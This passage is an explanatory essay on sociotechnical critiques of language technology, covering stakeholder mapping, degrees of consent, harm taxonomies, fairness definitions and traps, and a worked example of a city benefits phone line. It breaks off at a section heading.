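# Sociotechnical critiques of language technology: mapping who may be harmed, as users or non-users, by choice or not

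## Language technology, its stakeholders and the kinds of harm

Language technology is software that processes speech or text, such as speech recognition, machine translation, text classifiers and chatbots. Its sociotechnical critics argue that when such a tool treats people unfairly, the cause often lies in the workplace, agency or market around it, so a better model alone may not fix the problem. For example, in 2024 Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, announced the rollout of Abridge, a program that listens to medical appointments and helps clinicians write their notes. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that Abridge records entire sessions, including therapy. Clinicians must ask for consent first, but several said that the consent process doesn't cover where the recordings go, how long they are kept or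 who has access, partly because nobody has told the clinicians either. Even if the notes are perfect, the patient has given up a recording of a therapy session on terms that no one explained.

The complaint comes from clinicians, one of whom sits on a union bargaining committee. The medical group's chief information officer has said that the group adopted the software after careful review and that patients and doctors received it well. If the clinicians are right, patients have lost control over who hears what they said. The complaint does not concern the accuracy of the notes.

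### How a model learns from people's words

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, it computes a probability for each possible next word in a passage, and software then shifts the numbers slightly to make the word the writer used more probable. After an enormous number of these corrections, the model can continue a text plausibly. Developers usually then train it on instructions with good answers, and on pairs of answers in which a person, or increasingly another model, has marked the better one. Speech recognisers commonly learn from recordings paired with transcripts, and text classifiers from passages that annotators have labelled, for example as offensive or harmless.

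All of this material comes from particular people. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, note that one well-known collection of English web text leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news. The preferences in one dataset of paired answers came from 28 annotators hired by Peking University. A model trained on such a sample works as if all language resembled it. Hovy and Spruit (2016), in *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, noted early on that such a model does worse, or fails, on people whom the sample leaves out. They also pointed out that a text carries traces of its author's background and situation, so even old messages hold information about the people who wrote them.

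A sociotechnical system is a tool together with the people, institutions and rules that make it work and act on its output. Kaiser's includes the microphone, the model, the clinician who checks the note, the wording of the consent request, the storage arrangements and the number of patients a therapist has to see in a day. The same software has a different effect when the caseload is smaller, because a therapist with time to write notes can leave it switched off.

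### Value sensitive design

Most of this work relies on value sensitive design to identify the people at risk, a method that Batya Friedman of the University of Washington and her colleagues have developed since the mid-1990s. *Societal Impacts of Language Technology* (Bender, 2024) reduces it to three steps: identify the stakeholders, identify their values, and design to support those values. A stakeholder is anyone who uses a system or is affected by it. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) defines a value as "what is important to people in their lives", with the emphasis on ethics and morality.

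In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning divide stakeholders into two groups. Direct stakeholders are the people and organisations that interact with a system or its output. Indirect stakeholders are everyone else affected by its use. Their example of indirect stakeholders is patients whose medical records are computerised. Designers of these systems often had insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses in mind and gave too little thought to patients' privacy. One person can belong to both groups, as when a city planner runs a computer simulation of urban growth and also has to live with the resulting roads. Being a direct stakeholder does not imply having any power, since an assembly-line worker may operate a system every day without a say in whether to use it.

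The boundary between direct and indirect stakeholders is not always sharp. Ziems and colleagues treat the patient as an indirect stakeholder when a language model helps a doctor take notes, but a patient who reads the finished note online interacts with the output and so becomes a direct stakeholder. The 2017 survey uses a slightly looser definition of indirect stakeholders, which includes people who "never or rarely" interact with a system as end-users. Bender also counts the workers who label training data as direct stakeholders. In practice, either label works for the patient as long as the patient is included among the stakeholders.

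An early study shows how listing stakeholders can reveal concerns that a study of users alone would miss. Researchers at the University of Washington wanted to know whether a large screen showing a live view of a plaza could give office workers some of the benefits of a real window. The workers were the direct stakeholders, and the team measured their heart rates and their performance on creative tasks. While working out who else the screens would affect, the researchers noticed the people walking through the plaza, whose images were appearing in an office without their knowledge. They surveyed 750 of these passers-by and interviewed 30. More women than men were worried about their privacy, whether the picture went to a nearby office or to Tokyo, and to one viewer or to millions.

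The 2017 survey by Friedman and her co-authors asks designers to give reasons for the groups they include and those they leave out. Following the motto "progress, not perfection", it does not ask for a complete list, since no list is ever complete.

### Degrees of choice

An involuntary stakeholder is someone who has no practical way to refuse a system or its effects. Choice is a matter of degree, and it helps to distinguish four levels: free choice, choice where refusing has disadvantages, no alternative, and no knowledge. Friedman and colleagues' criteria for informed consent in web browsers help to tell these levels apart. People must receive and understand accurate information about likely benefits and harms. They must also be competent to decide, be free of control or coercion, and have a clear opportunity to decline, then or later.

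Someone who tries a dictation program, dislikes it and goes back to typing has a free choice. Kaiser's therapists can refuse to use Abridge, but refusing can have consequences. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, the social worker on the bargaining committee, declined to use it with her own patients. But she told American Community Media that when colleagues face investigation over late paperwork, managers frequently recommend the software as a way to save time and avoid further discipline, which she considers coercive. Whether a therapist in that position counts as an involuntary user depends on how serious the consequences of refusing would be, so anyone mapping stakeholders has to find out what they are.

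In the "no alternative" case, a person knows about the tool but cannot avoid it. Bender's examples are callers to an emergency line who must deal with a virtual agent first, and a job applicant whose screening interview is with one.

People with no knowledge are in the position of the walkers in the plaza. People browsing the web were in the same position for a long time. Friedman and her colleagues found that in 1999 browsers still accepted all cookies (small files that websites store on a user's computer) by default, as they had in 1995, without informing new users. A pending lawsuit raises the same issue for recorded speech. Van Alstin reports in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* that a class action accuses Dayton Children's Hospital of letting the maker of Abridge, a note-taker, take recordings of patients offsite and use them to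 improve its products. If the allegations are true, a family could have agreed to the note-taker without having a chance to refuse this second use of the recordings.

Telling people about a system does not by itself give them a choice. A sign in a plaza could tell people that a system is operating there, but those whose only way to work crosses the plaza would still have no alternative. Asking for consent too often can also defeat its purpose, because people start to accept or decline by rote. And a person may have more knowledge of, and choice about, some parts of a system than others. For example, a therapy patient may agree to be recorded but know nothing about how the recording is stored.

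### Kinds of harm

Researchers commonly start from three kinds of harm. Allocational harm, also called allocative harm, is the unfair loss of a resource or an opportunity. Ziems and colleagues cite research in which language models were more likely to recommend less prestigious jobs to speakers of marginalised dialects. Representational harm is the stereotyping, demeaning or erasing of a group, and it can occur without anyone losing a job or a benefit. In *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Talat and Blodgett (2025) give the example of large language models routinely producing text that misgenders transgender and non-binary people.

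Quality-of-service harm arises when a tool works worse for some groups than for others. The standard evidence comes from speech recognition. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) cites word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, so these figures mean roughly one error for every three words from Black speakers and one for every five from white speakers. People whose speech is recognized less accurately often change how they talk to get a usable result, which is extra work for them. This kind of harm can also lead to others. If an employer relies on software that misunderstands some applicants' recorded interviews, those applicants can miss out on a job.

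None of the three quite fits the therapy recordings. The patient may have received the same treatment as everybody else, and the note may contain no stereotypes or mistakes. Shelby and colleagues widened the list to cover such cases. They gathered 172 articles and frameworks on harm from algorithmic systems, mostly from computing research, coded every description of harm in them, and grouped the codes into five families. Three are the ones already on the list. The fourth is interpersonal harm, which covers loss of control over one's own affairs, violence and harassment through technology, damage to health, and violations of privacy. The fifth is societal harm, such as the spread of false information, damage to democratic institutions, or the environmental cost of computing.

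The two new families together accounted for 134 of the team's initial codes, and the three familiar ones for 35. These figures count distinct descriptions of harm, not how often each harm occurs, but they suggest that an assessor who considered only the three familiar families would miss many of them. Talat and Blodgett add another kind, experiential harm, which affects what people think and feel. They cite an experiment in which Black participants, using voice assistants that made more errors for Black users, showed more self-consciousness and lower self-esteem than white participants did.

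Shelby and colleagues acknowledge most of the taxonomy's limits. It reflects academic writing with a largely European and North American outlook, and leaves out the work of community advocates. They finished collecting their material in July 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, so it doesn't cover experience with today's chatbots. They also warn that a ready-made list can narrow its users' imagination. It seems best to hold an open discussion of what might go wrong first, then use the list to check what the discussion missed.

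### Language varieties and power

Much of the harm specific to language technology depends on which variety of a language a person uses. A variety is any form of a language, including its dialects and the form that schools and newspapers treat as standard. Sociolinguists, who study language in its social setting, regard variation as normal in every language. They also hold that a variety's status as the standard "is a question of power", as Bender puts it, and does not come from anything in the variety itself.

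Two observations support this view. First, stigmatised varieties have grammars as regular as the standard's. African American English, for instance, has a verb form for habitual action, so "she be working" means that she usually works, whether or not she is working now. Second, the features that carry prestige differ from place to place. The prestigious pronunciation of "car" keeps the r in New York but drops it in the south of England, so the r can hardly be what makes one way of speaking better. The prestigious forms are alike in that educated and well-placed people use them. A shared standard is useful because it lets people from distant regions read the same contract, but this explains only why a society would want some standard, not why it has the one it has.

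Sociolinguists do not regard the standard variety as inherently better than dialects. On their account, when a system fails to recognise dialect, the responsibility lies with the developers, who chose what to collect and test, rather than with the speaker. Such failures are widespread. Ziems and colleagues report that language models do worse on non-standard varieties in text classification, translation, question answering and conversation, and that prompts in dialect may draw demeaning or condescending replies. Hovy and Spruit warned that if study after study finds one group's language harder to process, people may come to see the group as difficult or abnormal.

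### From 2016 to today's assistants

Natural language processing (NLP), the research field behind these tools, had barely begun to discuss ethics when Hovy and Spruit wrote. They searched its main archive of papers for words beginning with "ethic" and found three results, including a panel discussion and a book review. Their explanation was that researchers had worked mostly on news and novels, at a distance from the writers, and that social media had now removed that distance. In 2019 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and colleagues, writing about fairness research in general, named five "traps" that come from leaving the social setting out of a technical design. The same year the computational linguist Emily Bender began to present a typology of risks arranged by stakeholder. In *A Typology of Ethical Risks in Language Technology*, Bender (2020) still called it preliminary and acknowledged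 Hovy and Spruit's part in raising awareness. The tools considered then were mostly built for one task, such as translating a post or transcribing a call. Large language models are now used in search engines, content moderation, office software, medicine and law, and Talat and Blodgett observe that people keep putting them to uses nobody had imagined. A developer who wants to know whom such a model will affect must first decide which of those uses to examine.

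## Deciding whether to build, and what counts as the system

Before a team chooses which uses of a model to examine, it has to decide whether a model is the right solution to the problem and how much of the surrounding workplace or agency to examine with it. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) addresses both decisions.

Selbst and colleagues start from the way introductory computing courses teach students to treat a program as a black box, described entirely by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between the two. Researchers on fairness in machine learning likewise usually drew a box around the model and its data, chose a mathematical definition of fairness, and adjusted the model or the data until the results met it. But people care whether they get the job or go to jail, and that depends on what a recruiter or a judge does with the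 model's output. Selbst and colleagues conclude that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, and that ascribing it to a model alone is an "abstraction error".

Their recurring example is the pretrial risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. American judges consult it when deciding whom to release before trial. Apart from a few remarks on screening résumés, the paper does not discuss language technology, but its argument applies there easily. It presents five traps and suggests that designers work through them in reverse order, so that they first consider whether to build. If the team builds something, its documentation should explain what it found under each trap. The remedies come from science and technology studies, a field that examines how societies and technologies shape each other.

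### Whether to build anything

The solutionism trap is the failure to see that the best solution may involve no technology. A team that starts with a model and gradually considers more of its context may come to understand that context well without ever asking whether the model should exist. It therefore has to ask at the outset whether a technical solution suits the situation and its politics. Selbst and colleagues expect such a solution to be unsuitable where people disagree about what is fair or keep changing their minds, because code locks in one definition, and where the outcome depends on things nobody can measure.

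The remedy is to treat not designing as a real option, which researchers in human-computer interaction have long discussed. The team compares its proposal with how people do the job now, and with policies that would remove the need for the tool. For pretrial risk scores, one such policy is releasing defendants charged with non-violent crimes by default. For a therapist's note-taking software, it might be a smaller caseload. Sometimes the law requires a tool, as Pennsylvania's does for sentencing, and then the team can only move on to check for the other four traps.

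*Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a tool that was better left unbuilt. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement planned to use an algorithm to predict whether a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society". A group of computing scholars objected that no computational method could measure such a trait reliably or objectively, and the agency later abandoned the plan. Advocates objected similarly to using NLP tools on social media posts to predict who would turn to extremism. But a tool's limits are not always a reason against building it. Abebe and her co-authors point out that platforms may still have a duty to try to filter hate speech, even though no software can identify it perfectly.

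### How people will respond

A new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it, and a team that overlooks this falls into the ripple effect trap. The team should ask whether the problem it set out to solve will still be the same once the tool is in place.

Nobody can foresee every response, but some are common enough to have names. Rob Kling, a computer scientist, used the term "reinforcement politics" to describe how existing groups use a new technology to defend or extend their power. When two otherwise identical hospitals introduced CT scanners, for example, radiologists and technicians struggled over who could run them and interpret the results. The Kaiser social worker's account fits this pattern. She says managers recommended the note-taker to colleagues under investigation for late paperwork. If she is right, the software has become part of how managers discipline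 staff.

"Reactivity" means that people change their behaviour because they are being measured. Suppose applicants learn that a résumé screener favours the wording of the job advertisement. Many will copy it, and the wording will no longer distinguish those who have the skill from those who don't. The screener learned from résumés written before it existed, and it is now applied to a different kind of document.

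Tools can also shift what an institution values. Criminal lawyers recognise at least seven purposes of punishment, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a score for the risk of reoffending is mainly relevant to keeping dangerous people locked up. Selbst and colleagues worry that judges will come to favour the purpose that comes with a score. In hiring, a score for how well a résumé matches a job description could draw attention away from qualities that show only in an interview.

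Their remedy is to consult people who know the setting, work through "what if" scenarios, such as a new government or manager wanting to use the tool for something else, and run a pilot study. A pilot can show whether judges or recruiters follow the tool's recommendations. It is weaker evidence of how they will behave later, since people may treat scores differently once they have seen thousands.

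### What "fair" means in the setting

The formalism trap is the failure to account for the full meaning of fairness. Fairness can depend on procedure and context, and people can dispute what it means, so no formula can settle it. A team has to ask whether its tool can accommodate such a concept.

One difficulty is that reasonable formulas conflict. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, sort the common ones into three families. Independence requires the tool to give a positive result at the same rate in every group. Separation requires the same error rates in every group. Sufficiency requires a given result to be equally reliable whichever group a person belongs to. In symbols, with S for the group, Y for the truth and Ŷ for the tool's answer, the three conditions are:

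- independence: P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)
- separation: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1
- sufficiency: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, S = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, S = 1), for ŷ = 0 and ŷ = 1

Suppose a forum runs an abuse filter on 100 posts from speakers of each of two language varieties. Twenty of the first group's posts are abusive, and ten of the second's are. In both groups the filter catches 80% of the abusive posts and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, so it satisfies separation. In the first group it flags 16 abusive posts and 8 harmless ones, so a third of the flags are mistakes. In the second it flags 8 abusive posts and 9 harmless ones, so more than half are mistakes. The second group can fairly complain that flags on its posts are less reliable, and the developer can accurately reply that the filter has the same error rates on abusive and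 harmless posts for both groups.

No adjustment will satisfy both sides, because a tool can meet both separation and sufficiency only if the true rates are the same in both groups or the tool makes no mistakes. The dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for defendants, involved the same conflict. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed by race, and its maker, Northpointe, answered that its scores were equally accurate for each group.

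Mathematics can't determine which definition to use, so the choice has to depend on the harm each mistake does in the setting. When a résumé screener rejects a suitable applicant, that person loses the chance at the job, whereas passing an unsuitable one means an extra interview for the employer. Wrongful rejections therefore seem the greater concern. Selbst and colleagues rank the two the other way round, but their reasons support this order. In pretrial detention, they worry most about people wrongly scored as dangerous, because those people stay in jail.

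Every formula for fairness may also leave out something essential. Most mathematical definitions cover only outcomes, but the reason for a decision can matter too. An employer may legally dismiss someone for some reasons, but not because of her race. Ideas of fairness also change through elections, court cases and campaigns, and anyone who fixes one of them in code takes a side.

Selbst and colleagues turn for a remedy to Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who studied how societies settle on one version of a technology. At first, different groups see different problems for it to solve. "Closure" comes when the groups that count regard the problem as solved, sometimes because someone has redefined it to fit the existing solution. On the forum, moderators may want fewer complaints, targets of abuse may want posts gone quickly, and speakers of the second variety may want their harmless posts left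 alone. A team that picks an error rate before hearing from all of them has decided whose problem counts. The team can keep the question open after release by giving people a way to contest individual decisions.

The gap between formulas for fairness and wider ideas of it has not closed since 2019. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) examined 45 literature reviews from software engineering and 25 articles from the human sciences. All 45 reviews defined fairness by how a system distributes its results, and 19 also treated it as a formal property of the system. The human-science articles put more weight on history, inequality and power. Some of this contrast comes from the selection, because one criterion for including a human-science article was that it criticised engineers' approaches. Nineteen of the engineering reviews also defined fairness by how decisions are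 made, so engineers have not ignored procedure altogether.

### Whether the tool fits the place of use

Programmers value code that works anywhere, but a tool designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. Failing to see this is called the portability trap. For example, an abuse filter trained on a newspaper's website comments may remove the friendly insults that players trade on a gaming forum. The team therefore needs to ask whether the tool's assumptions hold where people will use it.

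The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had allowed for different electrical sockets, but not for the way villages shared generators or paid for electricity. Akrich calls the pattern of use that designers build into a product a "script", which works only where the people and arrangements it relies on are present. Selbst and colleagues recommend that developers write down the intended uses and limits of their code. Whoever adopts the code should assume that it may need changes or may not work at all, even if it is labelled "fair".

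Fairness methods also rest on assumptions that don't hold in every setting. Some assume that the data is accurate enough, for instance that past performance ratings show who was good at the job. Others assume that the groups are about equally able, so that a gap in the ratings reflects unequal treatment. A method that relies on one of these assumptions can make matters worse in a firm where the other is true. Statistical techniques for adapting a model to new data help only a little, because they represent a new setting as a change in the data, which leaves out things like a forum's rules about appeals.

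Large language models make this trap easier to fall into than it was in 2019. Their developers sell them for almost any task and cannot check every setting in advance. Much of the checking falls to the firm or agency that uses the model for a particular purpose.

### What belongs inside the system

The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. By 2019 many researchers were already examining a model's data as well as the model itself, for example by asking whether the labels were biased. Selbst and colleagues want them to also consider the people who act on the output. A developer may guarantee that a risk score keeps racial disparity below some percentage, but the guarantee depends on judges following the score. If they follow it only sometimes, or depart from it more often for one group, the guarantee may not hold.

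This can happen in hiring. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a job, and a résumé screener recommends 50 from each. Recruiters can select only from the recommended applicants. They accept all of those from group A and 70% of those from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Screener's recommendations | 50 | 50 |
| Recruiters' acceptances | 50 | 35 |
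| Selection rate | 50% | 35% |

The selection rate is the recommendation rate multiplied by the acceptance rate, so group B's is 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35. Dividing this by group A's 0.50 gives a ratio of 0.70. Under the four-fifths guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a ratio below 0.80 is evidence of disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. An audit of the screener alone would compare the two groups' recommendation rates, both 50%, and find a ratio of 1.00.

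The developer could bring the ratio above 0.80 by having the screener recommend 58 people from group B, since 70% of 58 is about 41. But the recruiters would still reject 30% of the group B applicants it recommends, and nobody would have asked why. Treating applicants differently by group may also be unlawful.

But the recruiters may not be to blame. Carey and Wu warn that equal selection rates can hide careless selection, in which a tool picks qualified people from one group but picks people more or less at random from the other. If the screener did this, the recruiters may have been correcting its mistakes. To find out, the team would need to know whom the recruiters turned down and why.

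The sociologist John Law calls this kind of work "heterogeneous engineering", in which designers consider what people and institutions will do as well as what the machine will do. Selbst and colleagues compare a model without its setting to a mobile phone designed without considering networks or data plans. For the screener, heterogeneous engineering means treating the recruiters' instructions, workload and incentives as parts of the design.

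The ratio of 0.70 does not by itself settle whether the employer has broken the law. Selbst and colleagues stress that the 80% guideline is only the first step of a legal test. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicants can then try to show that the employer refused an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires, and a screener could pass the 80% check without doing so.

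The guideline may not last. On 9 June, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC guidelines containing it rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. Former EEOC leaders replied that Supreme Court decisions support disparate-impact claims, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive rules on disparate impact in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. A disparate-impact case is also before the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*. Rescinding the guidelines would not repeal the statute's provisions on disparate impact, but American employers should check the current rules before relying on the 80% figure.

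### Can a model be unfair by itself?

*On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) takes the abstraction argument further, claiming that a prediction model as such can never be the reason for unfairness, and only its use can. This seems to go too far. The speech recognisers that made almost twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers harmed nobody until someone used them, but the gap was in the models, and developers could narrow it with better training data. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) argues that differences in a model's predictive performance could themselves amount to discrimination under EU law. One technical remedy it describes is to give examples from a minority group more weight in training, though this can have side effects.

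Context also can't explain every moral difference between tools. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares a predictive policing algorithm with one that processes video. The paper accepts that the social setting matters, but it judges the two algorithms differently even though both operate in the same unjust society. So a team has reason to examine the model's own behaviour as well as its surroundings. The abstraction argument still supports the more modest claim that a fair model is not enough to make a fair system.

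### What formal measures can reveal

Abebe and colleagues accept much of the criticism of technical fairness work, but they defend formal measures as a way to diagnose injustice. Researchers have used these measures to show gender bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words, and to trace the problems this bias causes in translation. Carey and Wu describe a case in American health care whose scale would have been hard to see without such measures. Hospitals and insurers apply a risk-prediction tool to about 200 million people a year. The tool used the expected cost of a patient's care to judge how ill the patient was. Black patients face more barriers to care and usually spend less on it, so the tool underestimated their needs. They made up 17.7% of the patients it picked for extra help, and would have made up 46.5% without the bias.

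Writing a formula also forces an institution to specify what it wants. An employer can claim to hire the "most qualified applicant" without defining the phrase, and individual bias can shape what it means in practice. An automated screener needs an explicit target, which applicants and unions can dispute if the employer discloses it. Some of the best evidence against relying on formulas comes from mathematics, including a proof that common definitions of fairness conflict.

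A measure risks becoming a target. Abebe and her co-authors report that some practitioners strictly enforce the four-fifths guideline while neglecting other kinds of discrimination, and *Fair by design* (2024) notes that an organisation can easily meet a statistical standard on paper by selecting people to fit it. Measuring errors can also steer a debate towards fixing them when the real objection is to the tool. Critics of video surveillance once argued that the cameras didn't work, which left them with few objections if the cameras improved.

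### Comparing the tool with people

A tool with serious faults may still be better than what it replaces. Selbst and colleagues acknowledge that judges and probation officers can be biased when they work without scores, so they ask designers to compare a proposed tool with the existing human process. In the hiring example, suppose that before the screener was introduced, recruiters selected 50 applicants from group A and 20 from group B, a ratio of 0.40. The screener raised the ratio to 0.70, which is still below the guideline, but withdrawing the screener could leave group B worse off. Checking this requires a record of the recruiters' earlier decisions.

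*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) cites a study in which a program for predicting reoffending was no more accurate than people with no background in criminal justice. Software that does no better than untrained people needs some other advantage, such as lower cost or greater consistency, to justify the new problems it brings.

### Where to stop widening the frame

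The hardest objection to answer is that every analysis leaves something out. The recruiters in the example report to a manager whose budget a board sets, and the applicants went to schools of very different quality. All of this affects who gets the job, and the five traps include no rule for where the analysis should stop. Taken literally, the requirement that a tool have predictable effects on its setting would rule out almost any tool, as well as most reforms that involve no technology.

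Selbst and colleagues recognise the problem, and say that including the whole network of people and things would destroy the benefits of abstraction. They suggest drawing the system's boundary around at least one technical and one social element, and stating which parts of the system an evaluation covered. In the hiring example, meeting this minimum by adding the recruiters to the screener reveals the ratio of 0.70 but doesn't explain it.

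de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, offer a more detailed way to look for what is missing. They accept that large organisations can't work without abstraction, because each department needs a simplified account of what the others do. A "misabstraction" is a simplified account that omits critical context and causes trouble when people put the result to use. The authors look for such omissions in four frames:

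- the algorithmic frame, which holds the model, its data and its performance measures
- the operational frame, which covers the people who run the tool and act on its output
- the organisational frame, which includes management, training and complaints
- the institutional frame, which consists of laws and social norms

For each frame, the analyst names a factor the designers left out, the mismatch this creates between design and use, the resulting limitation of the tool, and the consequences, including any in other frames.

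They tried the method on a tender from UWV, the Dutch public employment service, for software to match jobseekers with vacancies according to their skills. They concentrated on the six of its 17 documents that described the system's requirements, and found an omission in every frame. The tender promised better matches but gave no measure of their quality, and did not require the supplier to check whether the system worked equally well for different groups. Caseworkers could give feedback on the matches, but it was unclear whether they would see the reasons for them. There was no procedure for jobseekers' complaints. The documents covered privacy and security in detail but did not mention anti-discrimination law.

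These gaps can add up. A supplier with no instruction to test for discrimination may not do so, caseworkers who can't see why the system made a match may not notice a pattern, and a jobseeker who does notice has no obvious place to report it. But this is a forecast from documents written before anyone had built the system, so the analysis could not show that anyone had been harmed. UWV may already have a complaints procedure that the tender didn't mention, and anti-discrimination law applies whether or not a contract refers to it. Still, the attention to privacy shows that UWV knew how to write legal duties into a specification when it considered them.

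de Troya and colleagues leave the right degree of abstraction as a question for further research. Their definition doesn't settle it either, since an omission counts as critical if it causes trouble later, and a team has to judge this in advance. The method depends on having someone in the room who knows what is missing. A jobseeker reading the tender might well have noticed the lack of a complaints procedure before an engineer did.

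## Listing the people affected

Before a team can consult the people its tool will affect, it needs a list of them. Otherwise it may not think to ask, for example, a jobseeker who could point out that there is no complaints procedure. The team can start with Emily Bender's typology of stakeholders, which names the positions people can occupy in relation to a language tool, and then work out who fills each position.

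### How the typology developed

Bender presented the first version at a workshop in Cambridge in March 2019. It divided direct stakeholders into people who use a tool by choice and people who have to use it. It divided indirect stakeholders by the way the tool reaches them:

- Subjects of queries are people about whom somebody else uses the tool, for instance by searching for their name or putting their post through a translator.
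- Contributors to a broad corpus are people whose words are in a large collection that the tool processes. Captioning software may garble what they said, or a search engine may fail to find what they wrote.
- Subjects of stereotypes belong to a group about which the tool reproduces prejudices found in ordinary web text.

This version had no place for the people who label training data. Bender (2020), in *A Typology of Risks of Voice Technology*, still used the same five positions in February 2020. By September she had replaced the three indirect positions with two, harm to an individual and harm to a community, as slides from the University of Washington's *Societal Impacts of NLP* (2021) show. In October Bender added a row for people involved in developing the technology. D'Arcy and Bender (2023), in *Ethics in Linguistics*, published the version with six positions, which Bender was still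 teaching in 2024:

| | Direct stakeholders | Indirect stakeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the technology | Users by choice | Harmed communities |
| Use of the technology | Users not by choice | Harmed individuals |
| Development of the technology | Annotators and crowd workers | Unwitting data contributors |

Crowd workers do small paid tasks, such as labelling sentences, through a website. Unwitting data contributors are people whose words went into the training data without their knowledge. Groups in the same row of the table, such as users by choice and harmed communities, have no special connection.

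The positions overlap. The 2024 slides describe a program that underrates a restaurant's good reviews because of the name of its cuisine, and they list this as a harm to individuals and also as a harm to communities. Both listings are reasonable, since the owner loses customers and everyone who cooks that cuisine is at the same disadvantage. Such a harm is worth recording twice because the remedies differ. The owner can complain about a rating, but that may do nothing for others who cook the same cuisine.

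The 2019 version is still useful as a set of prompts. "Which individuals might this harm?" is hard to answer without a starting point, but people asked "About whom will other people use this tool?" can usually name groups within a minute or two.

### Whether indirect stakeholders have a choice

All these versions separate voluntary from involuntary involvement only among direct users. Most of the other people affected are involved involuntarily, though the versions might suggest that all of them are. A child doesn't choose how a parent's benefit claim goes, and a man whose former wife describes his income on a recorded call probably never learns of the recording.

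But some indirect stakeholders do choose to be affected. Suppose a woman asks her son to call an automated line for her, knowing that software will answer, when she could easily have gone to the office. She never interacts with the system, yet she has accepted its effects. Someone who donates recordings to a speech collection after a full explanation has also made a choice, but the table has no place for them because it only includes data contributors who are unwitting.

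Communities are harder to account for because their members may disagree about a tool. A member who refuses to use it can still suffer if officials rely on its results to decide what the neighbourhood needs. An organisation can agree to a tool on a community's behalf, but then the team has to ask whom the organisation speaks for.

Annotators also vary, though the table puts them in one cell. One may be a student earning extra money, and another may have no other work.

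It therefore seems better to record choice separately for every group, using the four levels from free choice to no knowledge, than to treat choice as a property of users. The team can then see which groups face a serious possible harm and have no way to refuse.

### An example: a city benefits line

A hypothetical city benefits office replaces its telephone queue with an automated line. Software transcribes what callers say, and a language model identifies the request, then reads out the status of a claim or books an appointment. Calls that the line can't handle go to a member of staff with a written summary. The supplier trained the speech recogniser on recorded calls to benefits offices in several cities, including this one, and paid people to transcribe those calls.

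A first attempt at the list might look like this:

| Position | People | Choice | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users by choice | Callers who could use the website instead | Free choice | They rely on a wrong answer and miss a deadline |
| Users not by choice | Callers with no internet access who can't travel to the office | No alternative | They can't get through and lose a payment |
| Users not by choice | Staff who take over calls and work from the summaries | Refusing has disadvantages | They spend calls correcting mistakes, and managers blame them for the delay |
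| Annotators | Transcribers whom the supplier pays per recording | Refusing has disadvantages | They earn little and listen to distressing calls |
| Harmed individuals | Callers' children | No alternative | They go without food or heating when a payment stops |
| Harmed communities | Speakers of the local dialect | Varies | The office underestimates what their district needs |
| Unwitting data contributors | People whose recorded calls trained the line | No knowledge | Strangers hear about their health and debts |

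The last column contains only guesses, which the team still has to check. The table is already useful because it separates people who would otherwise be grouped together as "callers". The man who could have used the website and the woman who couldn't may hear the same wrong answer, but he can use the website to check it.

The harm to dialect speakers goes beyond their failed calls. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two districts ring about the same kind of problem. The line completes 90% of the calls from one district and 60% from the other, where it often misunderstands the dialect. If the office measures need by completed calls, it counts 900 cases in the first district and 600 in the second. It therefore sends three of its five advisers to the first and two to the second, although the need is equal. A dialect speaker who has never rung the line then waits longer for an adviser. Bender describes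 a similar case, in which officials analyse social media to guide policy and miss a community's views because their software handles its dialect poorly.

One person can appear in several rows. *Participatory Research as a Path to Community-Informed, Gender-Fair Machine Translation* (2023) gives the example of translators, who may use machine translation at work and may also have produced translations that developers train it on. A non-binary translator also belongs to a group that the software can misgender. On the benefits line, a dialect speaker without internet access could be a user with no alternative, a member of a harmed community and, if the supplier had a recording of one of her old calls, a data contributor. Interviewing her about her experience as a caller would not reveal what she thinks about the supplier having that recording.

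Some of the children may also be direct users. In families where the parents speak little English, a twelve-year-old may make the call. This gives the team a reason to test the line with children's voices, which it would have missed if it had listed children only as dependants.

### Finding the people a first list leaves out

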